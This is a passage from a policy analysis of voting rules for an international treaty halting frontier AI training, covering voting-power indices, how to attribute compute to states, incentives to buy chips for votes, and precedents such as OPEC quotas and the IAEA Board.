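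Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, replied that the indices leave out preferences deliberately. The indices measure the power that comes from the rule itself, and a constitution shouldn't depend on current alliances, which change with governments. Analysts can also model a more complicated procedure by combining simple voting bodies. Felsenthal and Machover distinguish two kinds of power. The first is influence over the outcome, which the Penrose–Banzhaf measure captures. The second is a share of a prize that the winners divide, which is the idea behind Shapley–Shubik, and bargaining is essential only to this kind.

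A vote to lift a halt is better described as influence, because the consequences would also affect states that voted no and states that had no vote. Bargaining could still affect the result, since a state might sell its vote for money or access to chips.

Ignoring states' preferences when measuring voting power is harder to defend for a halt than for the European Union's Council, which votes on subjects as different as fishing and banking. A decision to resume frontier training might happen only once, among states whose interests the drafters already know fairly well. But a halt might last for decades, and a change of government could reverse the American or Chinese position.

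Procedure is another serious gap. If only a technical body could propose a higher compute ceiling, the parties could vote only on the proposals it chose to make. Abstentions can also change the result. If the rule requires 80 percent of votes cast and China abstains, the United States has 75 of the remaining 85 votes, or 88 percent, and can lift the halt even if everyone else votes no. The IMF also counts votes cast, although Leech sets abstentions aside to study the rule.

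Another critic, Max Albert, argued in 2003 that voting power theory cannot predict or explain real decisions and that political scientists could ignore it. He also criticized the assumption that every division of the voters is equally likely. He wrote that one could just as well assume that every number of yes votes is equally likely. This alternative leads to the Shapley–Shubik index and lowers the United States' probability of deciding the vote at an 80 percent threshold from 81 to 70 percent.

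Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *The voting power approach*, defended the original assumption with an example of 20 voters. All 20 can vote yes in only one way, but ten can vote yes and ten no in 184,756 ways, so somebody who knew nothing about the voters should not treat the two results as equally likely. Felsenthal and Machover also argued that the theory does make predictions, such as that the voting rule in the EU's Treaty of Nice would slow decisions in the enlarged Council.

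The IMF's experience gives reason to doubt such predictions. Leech calculated that only about one in 80,000 possible divisions of the members reaches the 85 percent threshold, yet the 2023 quota increase passed it easily. Members discuss proposals until they agree and rarely hold contested votes. States voting on a halt would also respond to common evidence. A convincing safety result or a serious accident could move most of them in the same direction.

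Some of the results don't depend on these assumptions, including Luxembourg's zero, China's veto at 88 percent and the powerlessness of three parties at that threshold. Under a yes-or-no rule, a state that is never critical cannot change the outcome, however the others vote, and a state that is critical in every winning coalition has a veto. Figures between these two cases, such as 3/21, are useful for comparing draft rules but are little help in predicting a particular vote.

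### Penrose's square-root rule

Penrose used his measure to propose how many votes each country should have in a world assembly. He wanted citizens of large and small countries to have equal influence when each country sends one representative who votes as the majority at home wishes. A citizen's influence depends on the chance of deciding the national vote and the chance that the country decides the vote in the assembly.

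In a country of N voters who vote at random, one person decides the result only if everyone else splits evenly. For large N, the probability of this is about √(2/(πN)), or 0.08 percent in a country of one million voters and 0.008 percent in one of 100 million. The larger country has 100 times as many voters, but each has a tenth of the influence at home. To give voters in both countries equal influence, the larger country's representative should have ten times the voting power of the smaller country's. Voting power should therefore be proportional to the square root of population.

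The rule concerns voting power, so square-root vote weights satisfy it only when voting power is proportional to weight. Penrose argued that this is the case when an assembly has many members and none has a large share of the votes. Felsenthal and Machover report that his proof was faulty but that the result holds in a wide variety of cases. Among the five parties, power is plainly not proportional to weight.

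Penrose's reasoning also assumes that citizens form their opinions independently. If people in the same country tend to agree, opposing opinions in a large population don't cancel out in the same way. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* cites Beisbart and Bovens, who found that when everyone in a country has the same interests, proportional weights maximise total welfare and equal weights make people's expected welfare most equal. A national stake in AI, whether in profits or in avoiding a catastrophe, could produce such agreement.

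Penrose's square-root rule follows from the way individual voters offset one another, so it doesn't justify taking the square root of compute, which involves no voters. Square-root weights based on compute would only reduce the largest holder's advantage by an amount that negotiators happened to find acceptable. Penrose's own version, based on population, would instead rank China above the United States, because China has roughly four times as many people and would receive about twice as many votes.

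## Whose chips count: private and offshore compute

The calculations so far have taken each party's share of compute as given. A treaty would have to specify which state each chip counts toward, and governments own few chips themselves. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from under 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025. A company can have its headquarters in one country, build data centers in another and rent the chips to customers in a third.

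Computing investments that governments outside the United States support in their national interest made up around 15 percent of NVIDIA's AI sales in 2025. Even these appear to be owned mostly by companies rather than states, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware.

### Four rules and one data centre

A treaty could assign chips to states in at least four ways. A location rule counts chips toward the state where they are located, and an owner rule counts them toward the state where their owner is headquartered. A control rule counts them toward the state of whoever decides how they operate. A renter rule counts them toward the home state of the customer who pays to use them.

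Suppose a US company owns 100,000 H100 chips in a Gulf data centre and rents them all to a Chinese developer. Colossus, the leading system in Pilz and colleagues' data, had 200,000 chips in March 2025, cost about $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts. At half that size, the Gulf cluster might cost $3.5 billion and need 150 megawatts. It would hold about half a percent of the world's AI compute, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts at 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

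The table adds this cluster to the five-party example, on the assumption that the invented shares left it out and that including it raises the total from 100 to 100.5.

| Rule | Chips count toward | United States (percent) | China (percent) | Gulf states (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Gulf states | 74.6 | 14.9 | 3.5 |
| Owner | United States | 75.1 | 14.9 | 3.0 |
| Renter | China | 74.6 | 15.4 | 3.0 |
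| Control | Depends on the definition | | | |

With a threshold of 85 percent, China has a veto under the renter rule but not under the location or owner rule. One rental contract would be enough to determine whether China has a veto.

The control rule gives no single result because three states have some control. The Chinese developer chooses what the chips run. The US company can cut the developer off, and the US government may be able to order it to. The Gulf host can switch off the power or seize the building. The chips count toward China if control means choosing the work, but could count toward the United States or the Gulf host if it means being able to stop the work.

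Governments can also buy more control without buying the chips. NVIDIA, Microsoft, Google and others sell "sovereign" AI services that promise a country more say over its infrastructure. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these services can increase domestic control but often rearrange a country's dependence on foreign vendors. Under a control rule, someone would have to decide how many votes such a contract was worth.

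### How other statistics assign activity to countries

Economists face a similar choice. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts output within a country's borders, whoever owns the factories. Gross national product (GNP), now usually called gross national income, counts what a country's residents earn at home and abroad. The Gulf data centre's output would add to the host's GDP, while the profits of its American owner would add to US GNP. In Ireland, GDP is far larger than GNP because foreign multinationals book large profits there.

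The renter rule resembles consumption-based accounting in climate statistics, which assigns emissions to the country whose residents use the resulting goods. Territorial accounting instead assigns them to the country where they occur. If a Chinese factory makes steel for a European buyer, the emissions count toward Europe under the consumption-based method and toward China under the territorial one.

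Statisticians can publish both figures, but anyone designing a voting formula has to pick one or decide how to combine them. The IMF's quota formula uses GDP, so it credits a country with what foreign companies produce there.

In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) apply the distinction between headquarters and territory to AI. They divide the supply chain into 137 elements, from materials to services. Companies headquartered in Switzerland are linked to nine of these, while production and operations on Swiss territory are linked to one. Vietnam's companies are linked to one element, and production and operations on its territory are linked to four. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of link alone establishes government control.

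### Current estimates of national shares

Researchers estimate national shares of compute from announcements, sales and customs records. The main estimates use different rules.

| Estimate | What it measures | United States (percent) | China (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues, March 2025 | Known AI supercomputers, by location | About 75 | About 15 |
| Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, October 2026 | Where AI compute has ended up since 2022 | 72 | About 10 |
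| Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) | Ownership at the end of 2025 | Over 70, for five companies alone | Just over 5 |

Pilz and colleagues searched company announcements, existing lists and other public sources for systems that had at least 1 percent of the leading system's performance when they became operational. The invented shares in the five-party example are close to their findings. But their data cover only 10 to 20 percent of such capacity, including about half of Meta's and none of Apple's, and a single new system can noticeably change the distribution. The apparent peak in China's share, about 40 percent in early 2022, may reflect poor coverage.

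The customs estimate covers more of the market. It relies on almost all advanced AI chips going through Taiwan for packaging, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). The report puts the US share of newly acquired compute at 78 percent in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's October figures include chips that China makes itself, which would not appear in import records.

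Epoch AI estimated chip ownership by dividing chip sales among buyers, using company disclosures and analysts' estimates. It found that Google owned roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute. The estimate counts rented chips as the cloud company's, so it shows OpenAI and Anthropic, which train some of the most capable models, owning very little. It also leaves out smuggled chips and does not track where chips are.

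Differences in date and coverage explain part of the gap between China's 15 percent and its 5 percent, so the choice of rule doesn't explain all of it. Secrecy adds uncertainty, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. The US share depends much less on the rule, since it is roughly three quarters by location and the five largest American owners alone hold over 70 percent. The choice of rule therefore matters most to China and to states that host foreign companies' chips.

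*人工智能计算主权* (AI compute sovereignty), by researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities, addresses this host problem by distinguishing the country where compute stands, the nationality of the data centre's owner, and the nationality of the company that supplied its chips. Its data cover nine public cloud providers with about 70 percent of the world market. The researchers counted 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large data centres, and found AI chips in 132 of them, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Those 132 regions were in 33 countries, 24 of which had infrastructure for training AI. Drafters could not convert this count into votes because it does not show how many AI chips each country hosts. It does show that under a location rule, most countries would get no votes from public cloud computing.

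### How export rules treat location, headquarters and rental

US export controls have used several of these tests at once. The October 2022 controls were based mainly on destination and required licences to send advanced chips to China. In October 2023 the Commerce Department extended them, partly to cover sales in other countries to companies whose ultimate parent was headquartered in China. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced caps on exports to most countries, but the Trump administration later rescinded them.

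Remote access has remained much freer. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), US rules generally let Chinese customers rent chips outside China, subject to checks on the use and the customer. The Chinese developer in the Gulf example might therefore be able to use chips that it could not import.

The United States has also tried to monitor such rentals. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) describes a requirement at the time for US companies to report large foreign cloud jobs on data centres they owned. It also discusses domestic regulation that would cover both training on a state's territory and training by companies headquartered there. The resulting overlap between jurisdictions is useful in regulation because two governments can inspect the same cluster, but it would count the same chips twice if used to allocate votes.

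The rules on direct sales have since loosened. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences case by case for sales to China of chips up to the performance of NVIDIA's H200. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that this could allow exports of up to one million chips. But *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports to the mainland.

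The stockpile equals roughly 3 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, since an H200 has the same rated 8-bit speed as an H100. It would be awkward to count because Hong Kong is part of China but a separate customs territory. A location rule would need to specify whether chips there count as China's, and whether chips still in boxes count at all. Counting only chips that are installed and connected to power would settle the second question.

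### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its researchers used indictments and investigative reporting on chips leaving legal supply chains, along with evidence on how many dealers operate in China and how much they sell. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. The researchers assumed detection rates from 10 to 80 percent.

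At the central estimate, counting chips obtained in breach of US export controls would raise China's share of compute by ownership from about 5 to about 8 percent. The United States might object that this would reward the breaches, but excluding the chips would give China no voting incentive to declare them. An amnesty would help a halt more, because inspectors need to know where the chips are. The MIRI draft, set out in full in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would in any case have its members locate existing chips and track new ones.

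Trade records are a poor guide to where chips are. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz finds this gap consistent with smuggling. If votes were based on Malaysia's records, Malaysia could receive votes for chips that had left the country.

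Ownership can also be unclear, as with the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, it imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips, but NVIDIA counted only some 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has established that all the missing chips went to China. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, describes a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. An owner rule could therefore assign the same chips to Singapore or to China, depending on how far up the chain of companies ownership had to be traced.

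### The choice of unit

何 reports that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of the compute, because it relies more on weaker chips. In the five-party example with an 85 percent threshold, China would have a veto if votes were weighted by number of chips but not if they were weighted by compute.

The H100-equivalent corrects for differences between chips by comparing their peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI. For a chip that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed. If the chips in the Gulf data centre were Google's TPUv7s, 100,000 of them would count as about 230,000 H100-equivalents.

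The choice of precision also changes national shares. In Pilz and colleagues' data, supercomputers in the United States had 4.8 times the 16-bit performance of those in China, but 7.7 times as many H100-equivalents. A state whose chips lack fast 8-bit arithmetic would have good reason to ask for 16-bit measurement.

Peak speed is also a rating, and Epoch AI warns that it does not perfectly reflect performance in use. Memory and the connections between chips matter too, especially for running finished models. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents, adjusted for both, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A halt concerns training, so drafters would need a unit that predicts training performance. If they accepted manufacturers' ratings without independent tests, a government could gain votes by encouraging its chipmaker to publish generous ones.

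### The European Union and Taiwan

Pilz and colleagues give one total for the European Union, 50,000 H100-equivalents, against 850,000 for the United States. If votes were strictly proportional to compute, dividing the EU's total among its 27 member states would not change their combined weight. Basic votes would change it, because every member receives the same number. If the parties set basic votes at 5.502 percent of all votes, as the IMF does, and the five-party example again had 154 members, with the EU as one of them, the EU would receive 0.04 percent of all votes as basic votes. If its 27 states joined separately, there would be 180 members, and the 27 would together receive 0.83 percent.

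Treating the EU as one holder would avoid some disputes about attribution. An American company might hold its European chips through an Irish subsidiary and install them in Finland. The location rule would count them toward Finland, and an owner rule that stopped at the subsidiary would count them toward Ireland. With a single EU total, both rules would count them toward the EU. An owner rule that looked to the ultimate parent would still count them toward the United States.

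None of the four rules gives Taiwan votes for TSMC's production of almost every leading AI chip. If votes were based on manufacture, Taiwan would hold nearly all of them, a more concentrated result than under any of the four rules. Basing votes on the nationality of the chip's designer, the third level in the Oxford and Aalto study, would give nearly all of them to the United States, since NVIDIA designed the chips that provide over 60 percent of the world's AI compute and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest.

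A location rule would also have to deal with finished chips awaiting shipment in Taiwan. If these counted, Taiwan's votes would rise and fall with TSMC's deliveries. Counting only installed chips would avoid this, but it would still be unclear whether Taiwan could be a party. China claims the island, most governments do not recognise it as a state, and UN trade statistics have no separate entry for it.

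If a treaty admitted only recognised states, China could argue that chips in Taiwan should count toward its own total. In the five-party example, even a small addition would give China a veto at an 85 percent threshold. One way around the dispute is to follow the World Trade Organization, which admitted Taiwan in 2002 as a separate customs territory, a few weeks after China joined, without calling it a state. Drafters could likewise attribute compute to customs territories, although Beijing would have to agree again, this time on a matter of security.

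### Which rule is hardest to manipulate

The renter rule is the easiest to manipulate. A government could have its companies rent capacity shortly before a vote and give it up afterwards, or rent through a foreign shell company to hide who was using the chips. Inspectors would need access to customer records that cloud companies normally keep confidential.

Ownership changes more slowly, and the largest owners are few and well known. But a company can transfer chips to a subsidiary or joint venture without moving them, and some AI data centres already have several owners. Epoch AI assigns ownership without strict legal or financial criteria. That is adequate for research, but states would contest it if votes depended on the result. A rule based on control would be even harder to apply, because governments could change contracts and laws to suit any definition the treaty used.

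The location rule is the hardest to manipulate. Inspectors can visit a building, count its chips and compare its electricity use with what the chips should need. Moving 100,000 chips would mean finding another site with perhaps 150 megawatts of power. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) also reports that US policymakers increasingly favour technical ways to check a chip's location. The rule would work best if it covered only installed chips in monitored facilities and averaged the count over a year or more, as the IMF averages GDP over three years.

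Its main weakness is that states could still change the count openly. Any state might build data centres to gain votes, and the United States could use export licences to limit how many votes others gained. An American company's data centre in the Gulf would add to the US total under an owner rule, so Washington would lose no votes by permitting it. Under a location rule, it would add to the Gulf states' total, giving Washington a reason to refuse the licence.

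## The incentive to buy chips in order to gain votes

Even if a treaty settled whose chips count, states could still gain votes by acquiring more of them. This is awkward in an agreement meant to restrain AI, because the purchases would add to the stock of machines that could train the forbidden models. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals carried a similar risk, since it once gave states' consumption of those chemicals weight in a vote.

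The argument that governments would buy chips to gain votes has four premises. First, a state that adds compute after signing gains voting weight. Second, the added weight could change a decision its government cares about. Third, the government can buy and install the chips before the vote. Fourth, inspectors count those chips toward the state's total. The drafters control the first and fourth premises, while the second depends on the voting threshold and the third on the chip market.

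### What one more chip buys

If a state holds c units of a world stock of C, its vote weight w is c/C. Buying x more units raises the weight to (c + x)/(C + x), because the purchase enlarges the world total as well as the state's own. For a single chip, the gain is very nearly:

Gain in vote weight from one more unit = (1 − w) / C

The gain from each additional chip shrinks as a state's share grows. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the leading designers' chips total 20 million H100-equivalents, somewhat above the Stanford HAI figure used earlier. With that stock, a state that starts with almost nothing needs about 200,000 H100-equivalents to gain one percentage point, while a state with 75 percent needs about 800,000.

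Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* prices NVIDIA's B300 chip at $43,000 and rates it at about 2.5 H100-equivalents, or roughly $17,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, the first percentage point of voting weight costs about $3.4 billion. Whether it gives the buyer any more voting power depends on the voting threshold, because voting power changes in jumps.

### The price of a veto

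In the five-party example, China has 15 of 100 units of compute. With an 80 percent threshold, it gains a veto once its share exceeds 20 percent, because the other four then hold less than 80 percent. If China buys x units and nobody else buys any, its share becomes (15 + x)/(100 + x), so it needs to buy more than 6.25 units.

China also passes smaller thresholds on the way. The table assumes that 100 units equal the world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents and that China pays the B300 price. The last column is the probability that China's vote decides the outcome when the others vote at random.

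| Compute China adds (units) | Cost to reach this step | Chance of deciding the vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3/16 |
| Any amount up to 2.5 | One chip | 5/16 |
| More than 2.5 | $8.5 billion | 6/16 |
| More than 3.75 | $12.8 billion | 7/16 |
| More than 6.25 | $21.3 billion | 8/16, with a veto |

A single chip is enough to reach the first step because it puts the combined share of the United States and the European Union just below 80 percent. This result comes from using round numbers, but real shares could also fall close to a step.

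A veto at the 80 percent threshold requires 1.25 million H100-equivalents, or about 495,000 B300s. Epoch AI puts the price of a B300 between $38,000 and $49,000, so the chips would cost $19 billion to $24 billion. These prices leave out most of the cost of servers, networks and buildings. Colossus cost $35,000 per H100 as a complete system. At that rate, the same capacity would cost about $44 billion, though it should cost less with newer chips.

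China's starting share matters more than the price of chips. If China had 10 percent of the world's compute, as Epoch AI recently estimated, it would need 12.5 units, and the chips would cost about $43 billion. With 5 percent, it would need 18.75 units, costing about $64 billion. The European Union, which has 5 percent in the example, would have to spend the same amount. These sums are large, but within reach of a major government that believed the decision was among the most important it would ever face.

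A veto would not by itself let a government lift the halt. To lift it alone at an 80 percent threshold, the United States would have to add 25 units, or five million H100-equivalents, at a cost of about $85 billion. It would not reach 80 percent through ordinary growth if it kept acquiring the reported 78 percent of new compute.

### If the others respond

At an 80 percent threshold, a state has a veto when it holds more than a quarter as much compute as everyone else combined. Once China had passed that point, the others would together have to buy four units for each further unit it bought to remove the veto. They would need to add 15 units if China added 10, and 19 if it added 11.

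Blocking a purchase is therefore much cheaper than matching it. If the United States refuses an export licence, it loses a sale, whereas offsetting the chips would cost it four times their price.

A government buying chips to gain a veto would also have to keep buying until the vote as the other parties added chips, and it might not know when the vote would come. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the compute chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the example, the other parties start with 17 million H100-equivalents, and China needs more than 4.25 million for a veto. If the others' stock grew 2.5-fold, China would need more than 10.6 million.

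A halt could slow this growth by reducing the demand for training chips. It might also make chips cheaper, and votes with them.

### Whether the chips could arrive in time

The 495,000 B300s are slightly fewer than NVIDIA sold worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. A government would have to outbid companies for them, because demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). The chips alone would draw about 0.7 gigawatts. A whole data centre typically draws about twice as much power as its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, so the government would need about 1.4 gigawatts. If the treaty counted only installed chips and averaged the count over a year, the government would have to start buying well before the vote.

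China has a harder problem, because its main potential supplier is subject to US law. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres anywhere in the world that provide significant compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. This restricts much of the compute rental that earlier rules had allowed. The rule also extends licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying US-headquartered buyers.

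The rule had effects within weeks. NVIDIA told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to a press report cited in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026). *No Red Flags* also estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted NVIDIA chips had ended up in China despite the controls. That is roughly the size of the purchase in the example, so China could conceivably get the chips without licences. But to gain votes it would have to declare them, which would expose the suppliers.

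China's other option is to make its own chips. Huawei's 910C costs about $20,000 and counts as about 0.77 H100-equivalents, so China would need about 1.6 million of them, at a cost of about $33 billion, to get the veto. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei shipped 600,000 in 2025. At that pace, making enough for the veto would take all of Huawei's 910C production for nearly three years.

The assumption that a state can buy chips in time is therefore most plausible for the United States, which already has a veto in the example, and for states it is willing to supply. The Gulf states would need 21.25 units, or about $72 billion of chips, to gain a veto at 80 percent. A large sovereign wealth fund could pay for them, but the United States would have to approve the purchase.

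### Oil reserves, catch history and battleships

Members of OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting states, are the best-known example of governments that apparently changed a figure because a quota might depend on it. Oil & Gas Journal's *Comment* (2005), by the former OPEC researcher Ali Hussain, lists sudden increases in the oil reserves that five members declared between 1984 and 1988.

| Country | Year | Increase (billion barrels) |
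|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 1984 | 26 |
| United Arab Emirates | 1986 | 64 |
| Iran | 1986 | 34 |
| Iraq | 1987 | 28 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1988 | 85 |

The increases total 237 billion barrels. Hussain's explanations include that countries wanted larger production quotas, which then depended partly on reserves. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Estimated Oil Reserves, Selected OPEC Countries, 1980-1991* dates several jumps differently but adds that they came without major new discoveries and while oil prices were falling. Some figures then stayed the same for years. Kuwait declared 96.5 billion barrels every year from 1991 to 2002, although it pumped nearly 7.8 billion over that period.

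This evidence of motive is circumstantial, and earlier estimates may have been too low, but the suspicion lasted. In *OPEC's reserves reflect politics*, Tippee (2010) argued that tying quotas to reserves encourages members to overstate their reserves, and observed that members began jockeying again once weak demand made quotas matter.

The OPEC case supports the premise that governments respond to a formula. It is weaker evidence that they would buy chips, because a ministry can raise a reserve estimate at almost no cost and inspectors cannot easily check oil underground. The closest equivalent for AI would be a government that overstated its chips' ratings or declared chips it did not have, though inspectors could detect missing chips by counting.

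Fishing is a closer comparison, because a boat has to go out and catch the fish. Governments that introduce individual quotas have often based the first allotments on each fisher's past catch. New Zealand did so in 1986, when it set up what *Fishing quota markets* (Newell, Sanchirico and Kerr, 2005) describes as the world's largest system of tradable quotas. Fishers who expect such a scheme have a reason to catch more beforehand, even at a loss, to build up a record.

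This motive is hard to tell apart from the ordinary wish to catch fish. Asked about heavy investment in the lobster fishery, a witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee attributed it to an attempt to maximise the catch, according to evidence reproduced on openparliament.ca. The witness pointed out that the alternative explanation assumes fishers know that catch history will count. Competition for the fish themselves was enough to produce a race on Canada's west coast, where the last competitive seasons for halibut and black cod lasted only nine and fourteen days and the catch glutted the market.

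At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, the powers agreed to limit battleships in proportion to their existing fleets. The American proposal gave some credit for ships under construction, but it treated Japan's new battleship *Mutsu* as unfinished and would have scrapped her. Japan insisted that she was complete and kept her. In return, the United States finished two more battleships and Britain built two new ones. In a halt treaty, a half-built data centre would raise the same question of whether it counts, and the side that lost the argument could ask for similar compensation.

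### Chips that companies would buy anyway

The main objection to the accumulation argument is that companies and governments already buy as many AI chips as they can. Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, quoting *The New York Times*, reports that investment in AI infrastructure was $318 billion in 2025 and that the research firm IDC expects it to pass $1 trillion by 2029. The $21 billion of chips in the veto example is about 7 percent of the 2025 figure. Epoch AI finds that five American companies raised their share of the world's compute from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025. They did this for profit, without any votes to gain.

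If commerce and security already explain nearly all chip purchases, votes can affect only purchases that would not otherwise be worthwhile. Companies would have no direct interest in their government's vote weight, so the government would have to subsidise them or buy chips itself. This objection seems right for most states most of the time. A small country, for example, would not build a data centre to raise its vote weight from 0.01 to 0.02 percent.

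The objection is weaker near a step in voting power, where the chips' commercial value makes votes cheaper. If China could recover 80 percent of the $21.3 billion by renting out the chips, the veto would cost it about $4.3 billion. A subsidy of that size could look like ordinary industrial policy, and other parties would struggle to prove that it was meant to gain votes. The objection also assumes that the commercial boom would continue under a halt. If companies cut their orders because they could no longer train larger models, purchases for votes would make up more of the market.

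Even if the objection holds, commercial purchases alone could still create or remove a veto.

### Fixing the date

The most direct remedy is to base votes on the compute each state held at a past date. Chips bought after that date would earn no votes, so the first premise would fail. A state could also scrap chips without losing votes, which would matter if the parties later decided to reduce the stock of chips.

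The date for counting chips has to come before governments expect the rule. If negotiators announced in January that they would count chips in December, they would start the race to buy chips that they wanted to prevent. But the earlier the date, the worse the data would be. Epoch AI's ranges for quarterly sales of particular chips mostly span a factor of about two, and its records for most designers other than NVIDIA and Google start only in 2024.

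States would also fight over the date on which chips are counted. By the *New York Times* figures, Chinese companies held about 244,000 H100-equivalents at the beginning of 2024 and 1.16 million at the end of 2025. Measured against Epoch AI's sales totals, however, their share of the world's compute fell from between 10 and 15 percent, depending on whether the first quarter's sales count, to about 6 percent. Beijing would therefore prefer the earlier date and Washington the later.

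A fixed date also means that vote shares quickly go out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so a count from the end of 2024 would cover only a third of the compute in existence a year later. States that built up their capacity afterwards would have little say, even though they could break the halt. Updating the count every few years would solve this, but states would again have an incentive to buy chips before each update.

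OPEC never found a neutral criterion for setting quotas either, though its members considered several. Oil & Gas Journal's *OPEC's challenge* explains that quotas based on past production lead members to pump more when demand is high, while quotas based on population can exceed what a country is able to produce.

### Caps and compressed weights

Capping a state's votes removes its reason to buy more chips, but can give other states more reason to buy them. Suppose the treaty limited the United States to 40 percent of the votes, as Intelsat's permanent agreements did, and divided the other 60 percent among the remaining states in proportion to their compute. China's 15 units would give it 36 percent, enough for a veto at an 80 percent threshold without buying any more chips. One extra unit would raise the European Union's share by 1.8 percentage points, compared with 0.9 without the cap.

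Drafters could instead limit how fast any state's weight may rise, for example to one point a year. That would stop a sudden purchase before a vote, but a patient government could still buy enough chips over time to gain a veto, and other states would have years of warning. Drafters could also forbid any state to cross the veto level after signing. This would work, but it would in effect reserve the veto for named states while appearing to follow a formula.

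Compressed weights, such as the square root of compute, also shift the incentive from large holders to small ones. One extra unit would raise the United States' weight by 0.17 points instead of 0.25, but would raise that of the Gulf states by 1.3 points instead of 1.0. The effect is strongest for states with very few chips, because the square root rises steeply near zero. This might be a welcome and cheap way to give weaker states influence, but it would spread chips across more countries and give inspectors more sites to watch.

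### Counting only monitored chips

Counting only chips in monitored facilities would discourage states from hiding chips, but states would still have an incentive to buy more, since each new chip would add to a state's votes as soon as its owner installed it under inspection.

Monitoring also works only while states keep to the agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if AI chips remain, a country that broke the halt might build a superintelligent system quickly, leaving others little time to stop it. If the parties dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Their proposal nonetheless keeps the chips so that existing AI can still be used, and relies on verification and enforcement. Allocating votes by compute would discourage states from dismantling chips, because every chip a state gave up would reduce its influence.

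The extra stock in the veto example, 1.25 million H100-equivalents, could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, 100 times the ceiling in MIRI's draft, in about 22 hours if it were in a single cluster. This estimate assumes that an H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second and that training uses half of that capacity. Training across separate sites would take longer, and the delay would depend on the connections between them.

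A government that wanted the halt to last could therefore buy chips to gain a veto, and those chips would make a collapse of the halt more dangerous. They would run permitted work under inspection as long as the veto kept the halt in place, but if the agreement later failed, or a successor government changed its mind, they would be ready for training as soon as the inspectors left.

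## Seats reserved for technologically advanced states: the IAEA Board

A treaty could guarantee technologically advanced states a seat on a governing board, with one vote each, instead of allocating votes by chip count. A state that already had a seat would gain no votes by buying more chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civil nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites for signs that material is being diverted to weapons, has reserved board seats this way since 1957.

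The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members. The outgoing Board designates 13 of them for their technical standing, and the General Conference, which includes all of the agency's roughly 180 members, elects the other 22.

### How a state gets a seat

Under Article VI of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, the outgoing Board fills the designated seats every year in two steps. It first designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", which includes the production of source materials, mainly uranium. It then designates the most advanced member in each of the following regions that has none of the ten: North America, Latin America, Western Europe, Eastern Europe, Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, South East Asia and the Pacific, and the Far East. In 1995 Western Europe had four designated seats, North America and the Far East had two each, and the other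 five regions had one each, according to the IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI of the Statute* (1995).

Elected members serve two-year terms, mostly in seats reserved for particular regions. They cannot stand for immediate re-election, whereas the Board can designate the same states every year. Every Board member has one vote, and most decisions need only a simple majority.

Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, used the agency's archives to trace how the Board grew.

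| Year | Designated seats | Elected seats | Total | Members of the agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 13 | 10 | 23 | 60 |
| 1963 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 75 |
| 1973 | 12 | 22 | 34 | 103 |
| 2026 | 13 | 22 | 35 | About 180 |

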